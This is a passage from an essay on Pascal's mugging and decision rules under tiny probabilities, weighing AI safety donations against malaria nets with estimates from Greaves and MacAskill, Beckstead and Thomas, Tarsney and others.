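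Suppose a researcher works for 40 years and each year's work is worth $250,000 of other spending. That comes to $10 million, which gives a 10^-7 chance of making the difference, about the same as for a vote in the close election. If the researcher's employer would otherwise have hired somebody 90 per cent as good, the chance falls to 10^-8.

The estimate of how much a billion dollars would reduce the risk matters far more than any of these adjustments. *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, uses an older estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would cut the risk from AI by 1 per cent. The post doesn't settle whether that means a hundredth of the risk or a whole percentage point, but prefers the smaller reading. It assumes 30 years of spending and a 10 per cent risk, so $3 billion would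 reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

At the other extreme, Greaves and MacAskill describe a pessimist who puts the risk at 0.001 per cent and thinks a billion dollars would remove only 0.001 per cent of it. They call this combination unreasonable but admit the question is contentious. The table compares the three.

| | The pessimist | Greaves and MacAskill's guess | 80,000 Hours' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
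| $1 billion | 10^-10 | 10^-5 | 3 × 10^-4 |
| One career | 10^-12 | 10^-7 | 3 × 10^-6 |
| $10,000 | 10^-15 | 10^-10 | 3 × 10^-9 |

The highest figure in each row is about three million times the lowest, and there are no data to narrow the range. For comparison, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, though they suspect this isn't why people wear them on short trips. On their guess for AI, a $10,000 donation is a tenth as likely to make the difference as that seat belt, and a career is a hundred times as likely as the seat belt.

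The pessimist's donor has only ten times the chance that Pascal gave the mugger. Kosonen calculates that giving $10,000 to asteroid detection lowers the risk of extinction this century by 1 in 33,000 trillion, or 3 × 10^-17, which is even less than the mugger's 10^-16. But that estimate rests on decades of astronomical observation. The AI donor's 10^-10 is millions of times larger but mostly guesswork, so the AI donation is less open than the asteroid one to the complaint that its probability is tiny, and more open to the complaint that its probability is unsupported.

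### Yudkowsky's rule and Bostrom's number

Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging, rejects any case for reducing existential risk that depends on "multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts". He argues that several powerful technologies are on their way, so if one project has only a tiny chance of affecting humanity's fate, another should have a better chance. He applies this test to whole projects. If an effort to make AI safe has a serious chance of success, each dollar still adds only a very small part of that chance, as in any large undertaking that either succeeds or fails. He would call the argument Pascal's wager only if the entire route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and someone used the size of the payoff to shut down discussion of alternatives.

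This fits badly with Bostrom's calculation, in which reducing the risk by 10^-20 is worth more than saving a billion lives. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, a ten-thousandth of a cent would buy that reduction. Yudkowsky has no reason to object to Bostrom's number if it describes a tiny share of what a promising project would achieve. But if it describes everything a safety programme would ever achieve, he would tell people to find a better programme, while Bostrom's rule would put this one ahead of saving the billion lives.

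Yudkowsky's advice is sensible for someone choosing among ways to protect the future, but only if at least one of them has a fair chance of working, as he believes one does. If every attempt to prevent an AI catastrophe were very unlikely to succeed, his advice wouldn't help a donor decide whether to fund malaria nets instead.

### When help does harm

Thornley's stranger either fixes the coin or does nothing, but AI safety work can also make a catastrophe more likely. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method made models better at doing what users want, but it also helped make chatbots popular, which drew a lot of money into building more powerful AI. People who work on AI safety often think some of the field's respected projects increase the danger, though they disagree about which ones.

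Even a small acceleration could outweigh the benefit. Suppose that each extra year of preparation before smarter-than-human AI arrives lowers the risk by one percentage point. Losing a day then raises the risk by

0.01 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.7 × 10^-5,

nearly three times the reduction that Greaves and MacAskill expect from a billion dollars. On these numbers, a billion-dollar safety programme does net harm if it brings such AI forward by more than about nine hours. With the 80,000 Hours figure, the limit is 12 days. The one percentage point is only an illustration, and Greaves and MacAskill meant their guess as a minimum, but a large programme could plausibly shift the date by days. Work that slows AI down has the opposite side effect, unless it hands the lead to less careful developers.

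Opposite effects cancel when nothing favours one over the other, as in the rival-gods objection to Pascal's wager. Greaves and MacAskill make the same point about trivial choices. Going shopping might delay a stranger's journey home and so change which child he and his wife conceive, and that child could grow up to be a tyrant or a great benefactor. The shopper has no reason to expect one more than the other, so neither possibility should affect the decision.

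Greaves and MacAskill deny that this applies to AI safety. People fund the work in order to make AI safer, and they think it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that it is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That is a fair starting assumption, but good intentions are weak evidence when the ways of doing harm are as specific as the ways of helping. Greaves and MacAskill themselves imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future, had no idea what science would achieve, and might have backed the violent spread of Christianity. They answer that we can allow for possibilities we haven't thought of and still act on our best assessment, but allowing for those possibilities doesn't tell us whether they are mostly good or bad.

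A donor who counts the distant side effects of AI safety work also has to count those of the alternatives, such as malaria nets. A child saved by a malaria net might one day help to cause a catastrophe or help to prevent one. Counting such effects in only one case will exaggerate the difference between the two.

Suppose that a project will either lower the risk by some amount or raise it by the same amount. The expected reduction in risk is the probability that the project helps minus the probability that it harms, multiplied by that amount. The table applies this formula to a $10,000 donation that would lower or raise the risk by 10^-10.

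| Chance that it helps | Chance that it harms | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10^-10 |
| 60% | 40% | 2 × 10^-11 |
| 50.5% | 49.5% | 10^-12 |
| 40% | 60% | −2 × 10^-11 |

With 10^11 lives at stake, a donation to AI safety matches one to GiveWell's charities if the donor is 60 per cent confident that the work helps rather than harms, and a careful look at a particular project might justify that confidence. With 10^16 lives at stake, 50.0001 per cent is enough, but at 49.9999 per cent the same donation does as much expected harm as a gift to GiveWell's charities does good. Nobody can judge a research programme that precisely. A donor who is unsure whether a project helps or harms, and funds it because so many lives are at stake, is therefore relying on an unsupported probability, even though neither outcome is unlikely.

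## Decision rules for small probabilities and large stakes

Suppose a donor knows how many lives are at stake and is sure that giving $10,000 to AI safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in ten billion. She still has to decide whether to act on such a small chance when the same money would save two people from malaria. If she maximises expected value, she gives to AI safety. But the same rule leads Pascal to hand over his wallet in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, so philosophers have looked for a better one.

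### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) presents the paradox that now dominates this debate. In it, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and reduces the probability of getting it by a thousandth of its current value.

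| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 2 in 10^22 |

Each trade looks like a bargain, yet hardly anyone would prefer the last ticket to the first, because after 50,000 trades you predictably die that night.

You could insist that the last ticket really is better. This is fanaticism, the view that for any sure good, some larger good is better to pursue however small its probability. (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness.)

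Or you could turn down one of the trades. But if ten times as many years is too little for you, the devil can raise his offer. As long as some number of years would persuade you at every step, he can still lead you to the bottom of the table. To stop him, you must at some point refuse to give up a thousandth of your chance, no matter how large the reward. Beckstead and Thomas call this refusal timidity.

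The remaining option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first. That means giving up transitivity, the rule that anything better than the better of two options is also better than the worse one. Someone who gives it up might pay a penny for each of the 50,000 trades and another penny to swap the last ticket for the first, which would leave them with the ticket they started with and $500 poorer.

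Beckstead and Thomas have a second argument against timidity, which may seem the least bad of the three. In their example, a machine has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer offers to modify it so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 people in 99 per cent of cases and 999 in the other 1 per cent. That is plainly an improvement. She can repeat the offer, each time saving ten times as many people in the common case and one fewer in the rare case. After 1,000 modifications, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person who prefers the original machine has to say which modification made things worse.

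The devil's final offer, however, is far larger than anything in the argument about AI. At his rate, going from one life to 10^52 takes 52 trades and only lowers the chance to 95 per cent. To get from ten lives for certain to Bostrom's 10^52 lives at a probability of 10^-20, you would have to make 51 tenfold trades that each cut the chance by about 59 per cent. You can refuse trades like that without being timid, as long as a large enough reward would change your mind. But if you rejected Bostrom's number by refusing all such trades alike, you would also be too cautious in ordinary decisions. For example, you would rather save ten people for certain than take a 50 per cent chance of saving 58.

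### Ignoring small chances

The oldest way to keep tiny chances of huge stakes from dominating a decision is to ignore any chance below some threshold. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714. Later in the century, the naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, a danger such men ignore. The Marquis de Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton set his at 1 in 2 quadrillion. Nicholas Smith names no figure. *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, by Hájek and Jackson, quotes a passage in which he claims only that every decision has some threshold below which a rational person need not consider an outcome.

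Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times Monton's, and the donor's one in ten billion lies between them. Wherever the threshold is set, a chance of saving 10^80 people that is just below it counts for less than a chance of saving one person that is just above it.

The rule also depends on how you divide up outcomes. Suppose the devil offers you an even chance of ten happy years. You could spend those years in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any threshold. If you treat each way as a separate outcome, the rule requires you to ignore them all and value the offer at nothing. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best. You ignore a good outcome only if the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and a bad outcome only if the chance of doing at least that badly is below it.

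This repair works against Bostrom's mugger, but it has an awkward result for AI. Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving and a donation raises it to 90.00000001 per cent. Neither survival nor extinction is improbable, so the repaired rule ignores neither and gives the donation its full expected value. It also gives full value to paying Thornley's stranger to fix God's coin, because heaven already has a 50 per cent chance. Anyone who wants to refuse the stranger has to ignore small chances of making the difference as well as small chances of an outcome.

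Under such a rule, what people should do depends on whether they count their acts singly or together, as it did for Kosonen's asteroid interceptors. On Greaves and MacAskill's guess, a foundation that spends a billion dollars on AI safety has a 10^-5 chance of making the difference, which is just above Condorcet's threshold, so it has a reason to give. If 100,000 donors instead give $10,000 each to the same projects, each donor's chance is 10^-10, and each should ignore it, even though their money pays for the same work. Hájek and Jackson report another of Kosonen's objections, that people who ignore small chances can accept a series of bets that is guaranteed to lose them money.

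Counting acts together might avoid this, but nobody has a principled way to say which acts belong together. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* treats each choice as part of a series of decisions and argues that nearly everyone would want to follow expected value throughout the series, because good and bad luck tend to even out. This argument works for moderately small chances. Someone who takes 10,000 independent gambles with a 10^-5 chance each has a 9.5 per cent chance that at least one pays off. With chances of 10^-20, the same series has only a 10^-16 chance of achieving anything, which is too small for luck to even out.

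### A ceiling on value

Another way to be timid is to count every probability but put a ceiling on how good an outcome can be. Suppose nothing could be better than 10^11 happy lives, roughly the number of people who have ever lived. The prizes on the devil's later tickets would then be almost equally good, so you would have no reason to accept a lower chance of winning for more years.

Such a ceiling greatly reduces the stakes, though a case for AI safety remains. Futures of 10^16 and 10^52 lives would both count as about 10^11 lives. A billion dollars spent on AI safety would do as much good as the same sum given to GiveWell's charities if it lowered the risk by 2 × 10^-6, and Greaves and MacAskill guess that it would lower the risk by five times that much. But a reduction of 10^-20 would be worth only a billionth of a life.

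A ceiling distorts choices that involve no small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. In the first, heads brings 10^10 years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10^80 years and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If 10^10 years is already close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery matters more than multiplying the happy years by 10^70.

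A ceiling on value also makes distant events relevant to choices on Earth. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a faraway galaxy is full of happy people. One machine will create a trillion lives on Earth if that galaxy is full. Another has a 10^-14 chance of creating a single life on Earth, and only if the galaxy is empty. The first machine offers a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the chance. But if the distant population would bring the world's value close enough to the ceiling, the second machine is better under a theory with a ceiling. Few people would accept that the value of lives on Earth depends on strangers they can never affect. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory has consequences of this kind unless it discounts distant lives.

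Many people would rather refuse to believe in the large payoffs than cap their value. One way to refuse is to apply a leverage penalty, which lowers the probability of a payoff as its promised size grows. Under this penalty, the devil could never credibly offer 10^50,000 years with a probability anywhere near 2 in 10^22. This is a reason not to expect such an offer, but it doesn't settle what to choose if you get one.

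For AI, doubt about a very large future also has to be extreme to change the conclusion. A future of 10^52 lives contributes more expected lives than one limited to the 10^16 that Earth could hold, unless the larger future has a probability below 10^-36. No evidence about space travel or digital minds comes close to justifying that much confidence that the larger future won't happen.

### Stochastic dominance

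Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019) proposes a different kind of rule, based on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. For example, suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Both give an even chance of winning at least $1, but only the second gives any chance of winning $2, so it dominates the first.

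Almost everyone agrees that you shouldn't choose a dominated option. Tarsney suggests that rationality requires nothing more, so you may choose any option that isn't dominated. This rule looks far too permissive. Suppose you can either save one life for certain or take a 99 per cent chance of saving a million. The first option gives you a higher chance of saving at least one person. Neither option dominates the other, so you could apparently choose either.

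Tarsney replies that people who care about the total amount of good in the world should look at the total. They don't know how much good exists elsewhere, and this background uncertainty changes the comparison. Suppose that you give a 50 per cent chance to the total lying within some range that is s lives wide, and consider a target near the middle of that range. Saving one life gets the world to the target only if it would otherwise have fallen less than one life short, which has a probability of about

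0.5 ÷ s.

Now consider a long shot that has a probability p of securing an astronomically large future. It gets the world to the target if it succeeds and the world would otherwise have fallen short, which has a probability of about

0.5 × p.

The long shot therefore does better at this target when p is greater than 1/s. To dominate, it must also do better at every other target, including very low ones. It does if the probabilities of extreme totals fall off slowly enough, no faster than exponentially. Tarsney argues that they do, because if someone gives even a little credence to a distribution with such slowly falling probabilities, their overall distribution will have them too.

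He considers 10^9 lives a conservative figure for s. The long shot then dominates saving one life if its probability is well above 10^-9, so everyone who cares about the total has to choose it. If its probability is 10^-30, they may choose either option.

The rule stays close to expected value for ordinary gambles. Tarsney considers an option with a 50 per cent chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two people. Its expected value is positive when p exceeds 25 per cent. Even if the agent is 95 per cent sure of the background total to within 500 lives either way, the option dominates doing nothing once p reaches about 25.2 per cent. If the option could save 2,000 people instead of two, its expected value is positive when p exceeds 0.025 per cent, but it dominates doing nothing only once p reaches about 0.3 per cent, twelve times as high.

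The limit of 10^-9 applies to a choice between a long shot and saving one life. A billion dollars could save 200,000 people from malaria, so with s at 10^9, spending the money on AI safety has to lower the risk by about 200,000 ÷ 10^9, or 2 × 10^-4, to dominate. Greaves and MacAskill guess that it would lower the risk by 10^-5, which is twenty times too small. That reduction would be enough if s were above 2 × 10^10, and Tarsney thinks s should be much larger than 10^9, since nobody knows how many galaxies exist or how many contain life.

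But if s can be that large, the limit may not exclude much. Someone whose uncertainty covers a range of 10^30 lives would have to choose a chance of around 10^-30 of an astronomical payoff over saving one person. The less people know about life in other galaxies, the smaller the probabilities they have to act on. Tarsney accepts these results because the argument against choosing dominated options is so strong, but they make his rule a weaker defence against Pascalian reasoning than it first appears.

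### The case for fanaticism

Since every way of avoiding fanaticism has such strange consequences, perhaps people should accept it, as Wilkinson (2020) argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism*. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper gives the example of someone with £1,500 to donate. One charity would spend it on mosquito nets and very probably save a life. The other wants to simulate brains so that valuable lives can continue indefinitely, which is probably physically impossible. A fanatic supports the second charity if its expected value is high enough.

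Wilkinson doesn't deny that this sounds absurd, but he thinks rejecting it is worse. Anyone who rejects it must turn down trades as attractive as the devil's. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability determine their choices. Their choices may also depend on remote events. If they put a ceiling on the total value of history, for instance, a discovery about how well the ancient Egyptians lived could affect whether to buy mosquito nets today.

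His last argument uses the kind of uncertainty that Tarsney relies on. Suppose you don't know how good life was in ancient India, and your uncertainty is wide enough for the long shot to dominate the sure thing, so you have to prefer the long shot. But suppose you also reject fanaticism and think ancient India is irrelevant to what you should do now. Then you know that if a historian told you how good life was there, you would prefer the sure thing, whatever the answer. It seems irrational to choose the long shot when you know that learning more would change your mind.

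Fanatics have the same problem, though. The St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of saving two people, a 1/4 chance of saving four, a 1/8 chance of saving eight, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one expected life, so the total is infinite. Suppose a fanatic has a ticket for one such gamble and could exchange it for a ticket for another. The tickets are equally good, so she has no reason to swap. But the first ticket is certain to save only a finite number of people, so she too knows in advance that learning how many would make her prefer the second.

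Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examines Wilkinson's argument about India and Beckstead and Thomas's about distant galaxies, and finds that the principles behind them conflict with fanaticism if people apply them to every gamble. A defender can limit the principles to simple gambles, but then needs a reason to trust them only there. This means Wilkinson can't claim that his own view avoids the oddities he finds in its rivals, though it doesn't refute fanaticism.

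Fanaticism also makes the finite future almost irrelevant. A fanatic who prefers a tiny chance of enough happy years to any sure reward must also prefer the same tiny chance of infinitely many. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who can either build a utopia or keep looking for a way to achieve infinite value, which they are nearly certain is impossible. Fanatical descendants would probably spend almost everything on the search and never stop. Likewise, a consistent fanatic's main reason to prevent an AI catastrophe today would be the slight chance that survivors achieve infinite value, and 10^52 lives would be a minor consideration. Beckstead and Thomas point out that she might still act much as she would if she cared only about the finite future, since a flourishing civilisation is also in the best position to look for infinite value.

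Some philosophers look for a middle position. Tarsney argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nobody can reject fanaticism in every case without giving up very plausible principles, but that people may have incomplete preferences. They could then leave a certain good and a tiny chance of a vast one unranked, and choose either. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, defends the common-sense view that a tiny chance of a vast good is sometimes not worth giving up a smaller, certain one. Both positions would allow a donor to choose malaria nets without making it a mistake to choose AI safety.

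People who are unsure which rule is right may end up as fanatics anyway. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident in a ceiling on value and 1 per cent confident in unlimited expected value, and averages the two on a common scale. Even at 1 per cent weight, 10^52 lives on the unlimited view count as 10^50, so the ceiling hardly affects the total. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, treats this as a problem for averaging moral theories. Someone could instead follow the theory they find most likely, though a small change in confidence might then reverse their choice.

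### A mugger who has done his reading

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour shows how these problems could arise without magic powers. In a pub, a stranger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger hands over extracts from Bostrom and other writers, and the descendant agrees that Earth could support 10^16 future lives. The stranger then claims that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. He says that the brewery funds the only laboratory that can make a vaccine in time, and that the laboratory will lose its electricity unless someone spends another £2 on beer.

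Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million. Buying the pint therefore has a 10^-15 chance of saving 10^16 lives, or ten lives in expectation. He objects that humanity has a 99 per cent chance of dying out later anyway, but that still leaves a tenth of a life, and he buys the pint. The mugger equates a tenth of a life with 200 days, although at his own figure of 20,000 days to a life it is 2,000.

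The research the mugger cites is respectable, but it supports only the 10^16 figure. Astronomers can say how long Earth will stay habitable, but that has no bearing on whether £2 of beer will keep a laboratory open. Pascal's probability of one in a million is also high for a story in which a brewery makes vaccines, is short by £2, and can't find the money anywhere else.

Even if Pascal's estimates are sound, paying may not maximise expected value, because the money might do more good elsewhere. On Greaves and MacAskill's guess, giving $3 (about £2) to AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by 3 × 10^-14, thirty times as much as the pint does, so Pascal should donate the money instead. But if he agrees with their pessimist that a billion dollars lowers the risk by only 10^-10, the pint is more than 3,000 times as effective as the donation. Monton's threshold wouldn't allow him to ignore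 the pint either, because the pint lowers the risk by 10^-15, which is just above the threshold.

The mugger then warns Pascal that from now on his own actions will pose the same problem as the mugging. Pascal has to choose between two shops. Driving to one of them takes him past a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents an equally far-fetched reason to choose that shop, that its blue packaging might calm future politicians, and suggests that such possibilities cancel out. The mugger answers that they won't cancel exactly. With 10^16 lives at stake, a difference of 10^-16 in the probability of extinction matters as much as one person's life.

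Greaves and MacAskill's reasoning about shopping trips implies that Balfour's Pascal has no reason to prefer either shop, whereas AI safety work at least aims to help. But someone who maximises expected value can't ignore weak evidence, and as the number of lives at stake grows, weaker evidence is enough to determine what they do. Pascal eventually has to consider whether he might be required to commit murder.

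### Four reductions in risk

The table below shows where the rules give different results. In each column, the choice is between saving one life for certain and lowering the probability of catastrophe by the amount at the top, with 10^52 lives at stake. The three thresholds apply to the probability that the action makes the difference.

| Rule | 10^-5 | 10^-9 | 10^-12 | 10^-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
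| Expected value, with no limit | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Expected value, disbelieving in futures above 10^16 lives | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Ceiling on value at 10^11 lives | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Monton's threshold (5 × 10^-16) | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Condorcet's threshold (1 in 144,768) | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Buffon's threshold (1 in 10,000) | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
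| Stochastic dominance, background range of 10^9 lives | Accept | Borderline | Either | Either |
| Stochastic dominance, background range of 10^15 lives | Accept | Accept | Accept | Either |

"Either" means the agent may choose the action or the single life. Smith's rule has no row because he names no threshold, and giving up transitivity doesn't by itself settle any of these choices.

At a probability of 10^-20, the only people who have to accept the argument are those who maximise expected value without limit and also believe that people or digital minds might fill other galaxies. Buffon's threshold is the only rule that rejects the argument at 10^-5, but a person who lived by it would also see no reason to wear a seat belt on any single drive.

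Donating $5,000 to GiveWell's charities would save one life. By Greaves and MacAskill's guess, the same amount spent on AI safety would lower the risk from AI by 5 × 10^-11, which falls between the two middle columns. Monton would count a chance that large, and under the ceiling of 10^11 lives it is worth five lives, so the donor should choose AI safety under both Monton's rule and the ceiling. With a background range of 10^9 lives, she may choose either cause. Under Condorcet's and Buffon's rules, she should ignore the chance and buy mosquito nets. If the guess is a hundred times too high, she should buy nets under the ceiling too, because the donation to AI safety would be worth only a twentieth of a life.
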